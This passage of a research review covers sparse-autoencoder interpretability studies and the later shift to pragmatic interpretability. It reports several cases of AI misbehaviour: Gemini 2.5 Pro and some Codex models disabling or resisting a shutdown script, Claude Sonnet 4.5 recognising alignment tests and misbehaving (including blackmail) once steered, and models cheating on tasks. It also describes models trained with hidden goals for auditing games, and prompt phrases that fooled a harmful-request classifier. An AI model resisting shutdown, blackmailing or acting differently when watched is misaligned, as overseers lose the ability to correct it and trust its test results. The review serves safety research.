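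They wanted to know whether someone who already had good methods would gain anything from SAEs. They started with five standard classifiers, from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. This guards against the common error of training many SAE probes and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test.

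With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can do harm because a probe may look best on the validation data by luck. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs:

- **Scarce data:** as few as two training examples.
- **Imbalance:** up to 95% of the examples in one class.
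- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Changed inputs:** test examples in another language, for instance, or with altered names.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions, and on changed inputs they often generalised worse than logistic regression. For example, a latent that fired on mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label was accurate for English text, so someone reading only English examples would have had no reason to doubt it.

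Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in October 2024, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts seeking help with biological weapons. On prompts translated into several languages and text encodings, a classifier using SAE latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one using the raw activations. DeepMind had looked for this kind of advantage on unfamiliar data and had not found it.

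The SAE had seen extra biology text in training, and the latents' advantage depended on taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On prompts written by people rather than by a model, raw activations did slightly better. The Anthropic team presented the work as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline that might be preferable when accuracy matters most.

The MIT researchers suspected that the baseline was too weak. Anthropic had treated the raw activations in the same way as the latents, taking the highest value of each dimension across the prompt. A single dimension of the residual stream usually means nothing in particular, so its highest value is not very informative. The MIT team built a better baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to, and compared the methods on 60 of its datasets:

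| Comparison | Share of datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|
| Both use only the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probes use the whole prompt, baselines only the last token | 19.6% |
| Both can use the whole prompt | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain therefore came from seeing the whole prompt. This explanation of Anthropic's result is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not have Anthropic's data. In DeepMind's experiment, using the whole prompt made little difference, perhaps because Gemma gathers information about the request at the end of the user's message.

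A better baseline also weakened the case for using SAEs to find faults in data. In a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent's classifications repeatedly differed from the labels and were often right. A majority vote of three language models suggested that a quarter of the labels were wrong. But ordinary logistic regression also identified many of the mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, a punctuation latent showed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers could have learned this without an SAE by running the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and reading the passages that activated it most.

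They called their study one carefully evaluated data point, not a verdict on SAEs as a whole. It is broader than DeepMind's single-task test, so it is better evidence about probing, but it doesn't measure how well SAEs do other jobs, such as changing a model's behaviour.

### Steering towards 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering a model, or making its answers include a chosen concept. The Stanford team, which included Potts, tested up to 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For every answer, a language model gave marks of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

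score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero for any of the three makes the whole score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for forcing mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge into an answer that no longer makes sense.

The team also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text. These are the averages for some of them:

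| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with a matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen using examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means subtracts a model's average activation on texts without a concept from its average on texts with it. Templeton and colleagues used a handful of examples per concept and had little success with this kind of method on Claude. The Stanford team used 144 per concept, and the method beat SAEs at both tasks.

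In the table, the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents did. A direction that detects a concept is not necessarily the one the model uses to express it. Choosing a latent by its performance on labelled examples instead of its published description raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

That jump in detection also points to a weakness in the comparison. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of latents on the website Neuronpedia, which tend to mention particular words and miss more abstract patterns. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions explained part of the SAEs' weak results. An SAE could contain a latent that represented a concept well but had the wrong description.

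Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) by labelling latents using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post with its topics. They kept up to 50 of the best matches between latents and tags. With the new labels, latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the Stanford study, although prompting still did better.

This corrects the earlier study by showing that some latents steer much better than the original averages suggested, but the comparison is not quite like for like. Wu and colleagues chose the concepts before testing each method on them, while Jørgensen and Hansen picked concepts that their SAEs represented well. Jørgensen and Hansen also reused the earlier study's LoRA score instead of training LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, perhaps because simpler labels were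 easier to follow, and LoRA might have improved as well.

Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because developers train chat models to follow prompts. That training explains why prompting wins, but the explanation doesn't matter to someone who just wants the model to mention baseball. SAEs would need to prove useful where prompting is unreliable or unavailable.

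### Removing knowledge

One such case is unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this on two small Gemma models, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To make sure that a model knew an answer before they tried to remove it, they kept only the questions that it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. A model that always chose the same letter would be right in only 6 of them.

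The researchers looked for latents that were often active on text about hazardous biology but rarely on Wikipedia text. Setting one of these latents to zero whenever it fired had no noticeable effect. To get an effect, they had to set it to a negative value, which moves the activation away from the concept instead of just removing the SAE's contribution. Doing this to a latent for evolution and natural selection changed the model's answer to a related question and did no measurable harm elsewhere.

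Unlearning many topics took more SAE latents and did more damage. The researchers compared the SAE method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on dangerous text. For a similar amount of unlearning, the SAE method lowered accuracy on unrelated questions more than RMU did, but it appeared to harm the model's prediction of ordinary web text less. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve greatly.

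They also tested whether the latents' directions mattered by pushing the activation along a random latent's direction whenever a biology latent fired. This worked much worse in one model, as it should if the latents mean what they seem to. It worked just as well in the other, which suggests that the SAE there was mainly detecting biology questions and then disrupting the model.

### Which measure of progress to trust

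In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned the failed unlearning experiment into one of eight measures of SAE quality and applied these measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Nanda and Anthropic researcher Sam Marks supervised the project. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, but the main purpose was to compare SAEs with one another.

Most work on new designs had aimed for better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues found that such gains did not reliably carry over to other measures, so reconstruction was a poor guide to usefulness. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together in a nested dictionary, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but came out ahead on five of the eight measures. With most other designs, a larger dictionary made concepts harder to separate.

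The new measures also had problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested them by scoring the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, following SAEs through training, and using artificial data with known features. Two of the measures were unfit for use. At some settings, both gave SAEs worse scores the longer they trained. These two were among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs had done best. The most reliable measure was a probing test based on the MIT team's 113 datasets, but even it distinguished poorly between variants of the same design.

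Smith and colleagues found a similar flaw in the usual way of scoring descriptions, which gives every latent equal weight. In a hypothetical SAE with 100,000 latents, 96,000 might each fire on one rare pair of words, while the other 4,000 are unreadable and do nearly all the reconstruction. This SAE would score as 96% interpretable on a simple average, even though most latents active on a typical prompt would be unreadable. The team recommended also weighting each latent by how often it fires.

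The team's own JumpReLU design tended to produce latents that fired very often and were hard to interpret, because its penalty depends only on the average number of active latents. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as fifty that each fire on 1%. Adding the square of each latent's firing rate penalizes the frequent latent more, since 0.5² is 0.25 and fifty times 0.01² is 0.005. The new penalty removed most of the very frequent latents with a small loss in reconstruction. But the team could not tell whether the SAEs were better, because the frequent latents might have represented something real, or the SAE might have split them into rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret.

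### What the team decided

The DeepMind team wrote that it was deprioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment" to explore other directions, though it would keep SAEs as one tool among several. The team no longer expected that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to understand. It had similar doubts about transcoders and crosscoders, the related methods that Anthropic's circuit tracing depends on. It thought all these methods were unlikely to transform the field soon and might never do so.

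The team also speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. But Smith and colleagues said they did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They still hoped to see research on why SAEs fail, on ways to train them with less compute, and on fixes for particular faults, and they praised Matryoshka SAEs as an example of such a fix. They said they might return to SAEs if someone made progress on the main problems or they found an especially promising direction.

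The DeepMind team called their probing results disheartening but not sufficient reason to change course. But studies of probing, steering and unlearning had all given discouraging results, and Apollo Research had just found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. The few successes against proper baselines mostly seemed narrow or contrived. In one, researchers used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. An SAE can probably isolate that concept easily. The team argued that if SAEs were a great advance, good uses should not have been so hard to find.

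Two of the supporting studies were not fully independent of DeepMind. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote the study of 113 datasets, and Conmy, another member of the team, co-wrote the unlearning paper. Both projects came out of the MATS training programme. The team had therefore helped to produce much of the evidence that persuaded it. This does not make the results wrong, and the team had no obvious reason to want SAEs to fail after spending so much effort on them. The Stanford study came from a separate group, so its similar findings count for more, though its numbers depended more on poor labels than those of the other studies.

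### Marks's objection and Nanda's reply

The post led to an argument on the social network X, which Marks copied into the post's comments. Nanda had said that SAEs were originally supposed to find concepts nobody had thought of, represent them crisply, and break a model's activations down completely. He thought finding unknown concepts was still promising, and that the probing experiments had tested the other claims.

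Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly and completely into concepts that people understand, a probe using a few of its latents might not generalise better than a linear probe. Marks thought the experiment instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which might be false however good SAEs become.

Even a perfect SAE could lose to a linear probe. Suppose that whether people label a request as harmful depends a little on each of a hundred concepts. A linear probe can give all hundred some weight, but a probe that uses 20 SAE latents has to ignore at least 80. Smith and colleagues had acknowledged that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and that they had become much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should win.

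Marks's objection does not apply to the part of the experiment that used linear probes on SAE reconstructions. A perfect SAE would rebuild each activation exactly, so a probe would work as well on the reconstruction as on the original. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe did worse on the reconstructions, which means that the SAEs themselves had failed to preserve information about harmful intent. Researchers already knew, however, that SAE reconstructions were imperfect.

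Nanda replied that the decision had never been based on this experiment alone. It was also based on the other failed applications, the faults that kept appearing in SAEs, and the shortage of convincing successes. He said members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. He thought it mattered because people need to detect harmful intent. He would have been content if SAEs had done slightly worse than linear probes, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

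This reply answers the charge that the team overreacted to one result, but it does not answer Marks's main point. If each failed task was a poor test of SAEs, several of them together are still weak evidence. The reply's strongest argument, which does not depend on any particular task, is that many capable people had looked for uses of SAEs for more than a year, had been free to choose the tasks, and had found little that held up against a simpler method.

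Marks accepted that some of this evidence counted against SAEs, but thought that some counted against interpretability in general. A linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model, so when it beats an SAE, this shows that the task did not require an explanation. Conmy also accepted the wider conclusion, and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability and had moved to other work.

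The two sides had also expected different things from SAEs. Marks had treated them as a sophisticated way of grouping activations, and had assumed for some time that if interpretability would ever be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts, which Anthropic's 2022 safety argument required, had more reason to be disappointed.

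### Finding concepts and acting on them

Three months after the DeepMind post, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, proposed an explanation for the mixed results. They argued that SAEs do poorly when researchers use them to act on a concept they have already chosen, as in probing, steering and unlearning, but do well when researchers start with a question and use SAEs to find the concepts that answer it.

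One success came from the authors' own earlier work, in which they trained SAEs on numerical representations of news headlines and looked for latents that predicted how many readers a headline would attract. A language model then described those latents in words, producing hypotheses about what readers respond to. These hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from rival methods, such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. The other main example was Anthropic's discovery that Claude plans rhymes in advance.

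Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The latents are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain information about a concept that the activations lack. With enough labelled examples, a method that uses the activations directly will usually do at least as well. But researchers have to specify the concept before they can use such a method, and it cannot produce a list of candidate concepts.

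The other reason is that mistakes do less harm in discovery. If a latent for "protest" misses a third of the headlines about protests, a researcher can still notice the idea and check it another way, whereas a filter that relies on the latent would let a third of the cases through.

The distinction fits most of the evidence, though less neatly than Peng and colleagues suggest. Anthropic's SAE classifier acted on a known concept and still did well on translated prompts. Discovery needs baselines too, because ordinary probes also found the faults in the MIT team's datasets. In Anthropic's biology study, however, the latents did have an advantage in discovery. They revealed that the classifiers associated requests for academic formatting with harmlessness. Adding such requests to harmful prompts fooled both the SAE classifier and the ordinary one, while phrases the researchers had found from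 the raw activations were much less effective.

Nanda had already said in the exchange with Marks that most of the interesting applications of SAEs were in discovery and hypothesis generation, and that he was unsure whether this justified making SAEs the centre of the field. Peng and colleagues turned that remark into a general account of when to use SAEs, and recommended them for social science, medicine and the study of AI models.

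### What each side would accept as a fair test

Nanda wanted to test SAEs on tasks that people care about for their own sake, with serious effort put into the alternative methods. He was especially interested in debugging, or explaining why a model did something odd, and asked for suggestions of better tests. He did not consider an important task unfair just because SAEs might be poorly suited to it.

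Marks would accept a test that relies partly on people's understanding of the latents. For example, a person might read descriptions of the latents a classifier uses and block those that look irrelevant. Marks and colleagues had done this in 2024 with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. Profession and gender always went together in its training data, so the classifier had learned to use both. The researchers found the latents related to gender and switched them off, which made the classifier rely more on profession. A linear probe could not have learned to separate the two from that data.

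Marks thought the most important use of interpretability was supervising how a model reaches its answers when no data can isolate the unwanted part of that process. For example, a model might tell people what it believes or what it expects them to believe, and the two behaviors could look the same in every example anyone had collected. One participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often, since a team willing to invest in interpretability could invest in better data instead.

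Even on the profession test, simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks took this as a sign that the task was easier than it had looked and became less confident that the interpretability method would work on harder ones, but still thought few other techniques could even attempt such a problem.

Another reader suggested having the detector predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request after reading only part of it. The labels in DeepMind's experiment recorded what people consider harmful, while an SAE might have found the model's own, slightly different concept. A linear probe trained on human labels would then outperform the SAE without revealing anything about how the model works internally. A latent that matched the model's own concept should have an advantage in predicting behaviour, and the test would still satisfy DeepMind's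 rule that the task must make sense to someone who has never heard of SAEs.

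## What interpretability researchers turned to after the decision

Nine months after Nanda and Marks argued about how to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Google DeepMind's team took up the wider question of how interpretability researchers should choose their problems. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announcing that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They still wanted some researchers to pursue this aim as one of several, but they asked others in companies and universities to join them in a different kind of work.

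### Pragmatic interpretability

The team calls its approach pragmatic interpretability. Its members' main priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to turn out well. The team therefore argues that researchers should work directly on problems that stand in the way, and pick those where they have a comparative advantage, such as experience in changing a model's activations. In its view, they should also measure their progress on a concrete task.

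The team calls this a proxy task, because it stands in for a goal that nobody can test yet. For example, researchers can't yet look for hidden aims in powerful future AI systems, but they can train a current model to have a secret aim and ask colleagues to discover it. Proxy tasks are very similar to downstream tasks, which the team credits Marks with discussing earlier. The new name is a reminder that a good score is not the goal itself. A lie detector might score perfectly on a test set by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

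Researchers may follow their curiosity, but only for a period they fix in advance. The DeepMind team aims for two weeks. After that, researchers should look for a task their insight helps with, even if the task is only predicting what an intervention will do. If they can't find one, they may set one more time limit, after which they should move on.

They should also try the simplest methods first. In one of the team's own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied,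 so they never needed to look at its activations. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted despite the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

An investigation like this is not mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues readily admit. They sort methods by what they use and what they are for:

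| | To explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the model's internals** | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Steering, or a probe that flags misuse |
| **Uses only inputs and outputs** | Reading the chain of thought | Ordinary machine learning |

The team used to work only in the top left cell. It now works in every cell except the bottom right.

One reason for the change was that models had begun to cheat on tasks and recognise tests, which made them more interesting to study. The other was disappointment that larger SAEs kept capturing concepts that smaller ones had left in their errors, and that the errors showed no sign of disappearing. Models also increasingly reasoned at length and used tools, which made the computation behind an answer much more complicated. The team suspects that networks have some readable structure, which determines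 the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. It thinks that interpretability's successes have come from the readable part and that researchers have made little progress on the rest.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's leading example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. More realistic tests would have been hard to write, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model.

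Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed the model's activations instead. The best method used a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Write h₁ for the activation on a prompt that suggests a test and h₀ for the activation on a matching prompt that doesn't. The method is then

v = h₁ − h₀

h′ = h − αv

where h is the activation while Claude takes the alignment test and α sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, Claude behaved badly about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this subtraction, although the DeepMind team would have predicted in 2024 that they would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. Nanda was blunter in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, where he described the more elaborate attempts as useless.

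The 8% is good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but it doesn't estimate how often Claude would misbehave in ordinary use. If the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused some of the misbehaviour found in the tests. The DeepMind team doubts this happened but thinks it is important to check. Several other vectors stopped Claude from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours being tested for. This makes Claude's statements about being tested a poor measure of whether the steering has worked.

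The example also fits the team's own rules less well than it might seem. In the December post, Lindsey says the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. Researchers on another project Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then arrived at concrete tasks, such as making a model harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project early.

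Nanda and his coauthors think Lindsey's team can work this way because it has good taste in problems and is among the first to study the internals of each new Claude model. Most researchers elsewhere lack that access. Their explanation is a reasonable defence of the time limit for other people, but it also means the best example of pragmatic research depended on working at a leading lab.

### The case for aiming at full understanding

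The most direct objection came from the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in the comments on the post that choosing work by its foreseeable impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Ngo wanted more research that could explain something fundamental about intelligence.

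Ngo also worried about where pragmatic projects would end up. Work to stop models from acting differently in tests could help engineers make the models safer, but it could also drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, without changing the models.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from many limited improvements. He said that monitoring a model's chain of thought, for example, could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody ever explains intelligence from first principles. The disagreement turned out to be less about interpretability than about safety research in general, so no experiment on SAEs could settle it. Ngo thought that engineering without deeper understanding would reduce risk only with luck, and could do harm. Shah accepted that any particular approach might backfire, but expected the work as a whole to reduce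 risk substantially.

Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, but that the field put this aside during the rise of deep learning to improve more measurable results. If that history is right, interpretability researchers could make the same choice.

The demand that methods beat simple baselines makes this more likely. Explaining how Claude recognises a test takes a lot of work inside the model, while suppressing the recognition can be done by subtracting one vector. If both are judged by how well they suppress it, the explanation gets no extra credit, and over time researchers will drop methods they were learning from in favour of those that win the comparison.

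The DeepMind team argues that a task can test understanding, because a claim about how a model works should predict what an intervention will do. For example, members of the team had proposed that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. If so, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests, which anyone can check. The team would also judge complete reverse-engineering by results of this kind, and would welcome a complicated method that produced them.

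This works well for specific claims but less well for early theory. The team does not recommend starting with toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, because findings may not carry over to leading models. Projects that do start there need an especially convincing goal and proxy task. It is hard to say whether Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition, which gave the field its central hypothesis, would have met that standard.

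Nanda and his coauthors concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. Their recommendation is about what the next researcher should work on. They believe curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. But they find it hard to tell whether complete reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded, which weakens the recommendation.

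The ambitious aim still had prominent supporters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that recent advances had raised the "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. In October 2026, Cammarata made a new case for reverse-engineering, based on reading neurons directly. A month later, *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) described an attempt to explain circuits as things that compete to survive training. The essay, written on a fellowship and prompted partly by a conversation with Ngo, concludes that the hard part is defining a circuit and where it ends. This is the kind of problem Ngo had in mind, since few people would come across it by trying to improve a score.

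### Auditing games and the effects of training

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had run such a game, and SAEs were among the methods that helped to extract the goal. The DeepMind team cites this game as a proxy task that tests whether researchers understand what is happening inside a model, though it considers the game far from perfect.

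The game was easier than a real audit would be. The players had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a sophisticated search for odd text could solve the game. If a model acquired a bad goal by accident, its training data would probably contain no such documents.

Another line of work compares a model before and after a stage of training. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, in a MATS project that the DeepMind team supervised, studied what a model gains when its developers train it to reason. They had a reasoning model write solutions and measured how far its predictions at each token differed from those of its base model. For this they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ACDC had used to test circuits.

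The two models mostly agreed, and the large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. To see how the measure picks out such points, suppose the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 40% and the base model gives it 2%. Treating all other words as a single alternative, the divergence is

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.02) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.98) ≈ 0.90 nats

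If the base model gave "Wait" 39% instead, the divergence would be about 0.0002.

When the researchers let the base model continue from "Wait", it was fairly good at correcting itself. They guessed that it already had the skill but did not use it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the solutions and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. At those points, a steering vector pushed the base model to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which would be surprising if reasoning training had mainly taught the model new skills. The project started from curiosity and took on a specific task only later, which the DeepMind team allows.

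Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, in another MATS project with the same supervisors, tried to control what a model learns from flawed data. Every training example contained a misleading cue, and they had to stop the model from relying on it without changing the data. Marks had described this kind of problem as the most important use of interpretability. After several failed attempts, Casademunt and Juang removed the unwanted concept from the activations during fine-tuning. If a direction d of length one represents the concept, the change is

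h′ = h − (h · d)d

For example, if h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). The later layers no longer receive the concept, so training can't reduce the error by using it. The method could prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general.

### From probes to explanations in words

Linear probes had beaten SAEs in DeepMind's tests, and the team now recommends probes as misuse monitors that need little compute. In at least one partial exception, Nguyen and colleagues found SAEs better for detecting personal information, although the SAEs lost when the data was only in English. But a probe gives only a single score for a single property, so someone must know what to look for before training it.

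*LatentQA* describes a more flexible kind of probe, a language model that receives another model's activations with an open-ended question and answers in ordinary language. Training it requires activations paired with questions and correct answers, which are hard to collect because nobody knows everything an activation contains. *LatentQA* uses approximate labels that are generated automatically. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread announced a related method, activation oracles, in which researchers train language models to answer questions about their own activations.

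A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to turn an activation x into a written description, and the second learns to turn the description back into an activation x̂:

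x → description → x̂

Like an SAE, this system is trained to reconstruct activations from a form that people can examine, but that form is a passage of text instead of a short list of latents. Training rewards the two copies when the reconstruction x̂ is close to the original activation x. The team uses reinforcement learning, which can improve a model from a score alone, because gradients cannot pass directly through a choice of words.

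This reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that is useless to people. In practice, the descriptions read like plausible interpretations, and they became more informative during training in all three Claude models the team tested. For example, they included a user's likely gender or occupation when the context implied it.

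Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was in a test but did not say so. Someone reading only Claude's written reasoning would have missed these cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with other methods, including changing the prompt.

They also used an automated auditing game, in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This answers part of the objection to the earlier game, since these agents had no suspicious documents to search for, but they were still looking for a fault that researchers had planted.

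The independent checks are essential because a language model writes the descriptions, and it may infer more than the activation contains. If it reports that Claude suspects a test, it may have found that suspicion in the activation, or it may have recognised a situation in which suspicion would be natural. Researchers also cannot trace a phrase in the description to a particular part of the activation. They can therefore use NLAs to find things to investigate, but NLAs add a second opaque system and are still far from the goal of explaining a model through parts that people can inspect.

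Anthropic released its code so other researchers could build on it, and worked with Neuronpedia on a website where people can try NLAs on several open models. Outsiders can therefore test whether the descriptions are accurate, as they did with SAE latents. Kantamneni, whose earlier study criticised SAEs, helped lead this work.

The Jacobian lens, another of Anthropic's methods, also turns activations into words but uses a much simpler calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The original lens averaged these tables over many positions in text and used the result to translate a layer's activations into tokens. Some positions gave very noisy tables, which spoiled the average. The improved version in Ayonrinde and Lindsey's update sorts activations into clusters and fits a table Jₖ to each one, then combines them:

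J = Σₖ wₖJₖ

The weights wₖ are learned and mostly discard bad clusters. Suppose three clusters of equal size give 2.0, 2.2 and −4.0 for one entry in the table. Their plain average is about 0.07, but leaving out the third cluster gives 2.1. The new lens recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one. It is still a single table for each layer, so people can use it in the same way.

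### Where SAEs continued

DeepMind continued to supply SAEs. On 22 December 2025, three weeks after the post on pragmatism, it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its free collection of SAEs, for the newer Gemma 3 models. This fit the team's view that SAEs were still useful for discovery. For example, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models make up facts when they found latents that seemed to indicate whether a model had any information about a person or place. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers it would otherwise have declined to give, or decline questions it could easily answer. The release also gave outside researchers a new reason to study SAEs, even though DeepMind had suggested that the field was overinvested in them.

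At Anthropic, SAEs became a routine tool for auditing. Researchers look for transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and check which latents were active. They can then use those latents as probes on other transcripts or build attribution graphs from them. The number of active latents makes this difficult. If 100 are active at each token, a 400-token reply produces 40,000 activations to interpret, many of which concern grammar or particular words.

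Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried to reduce this number in a project for Anthropic's fellowship, described in the *Circuits Updates* of June 2026. They averaged the residual stream over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or one reply from the model, and trained an SAE on the averages:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

T is the number of tokens in the turn. In the example above, the researcher would read 100 latents instead of 40,000. The team trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, using a large public collection of chats.

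In one chat, the model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which would interest an auditor much more.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the two SAEs on many turns. Given a list of latents, it picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 74% with the averaged one. But it preferred the averaged SAE's latents as a full description of the turn 77% of the time. The ordinary latents often contained specific phrases from the text, which make a turn easy to identify but don't describe what happened in it. Averaging therefore seems to help with summaries, although the evidence comes from a single AI judge, and averaging could hide a brief but important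 event in a long reply.

Basic research on SAE latents also continued. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner reported that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. This could help with the weak steering seen in Stanford's comparison.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that, over the previous year, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of understanding models completely. The team now concentrates on research that it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

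One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write may soon reveal less about them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind had solved its shutdown puzzle with little effort by reading the chain of thought. If that method becomes less reliable, methods that examine activations will become more valuable, even by the pragmatists' standard.

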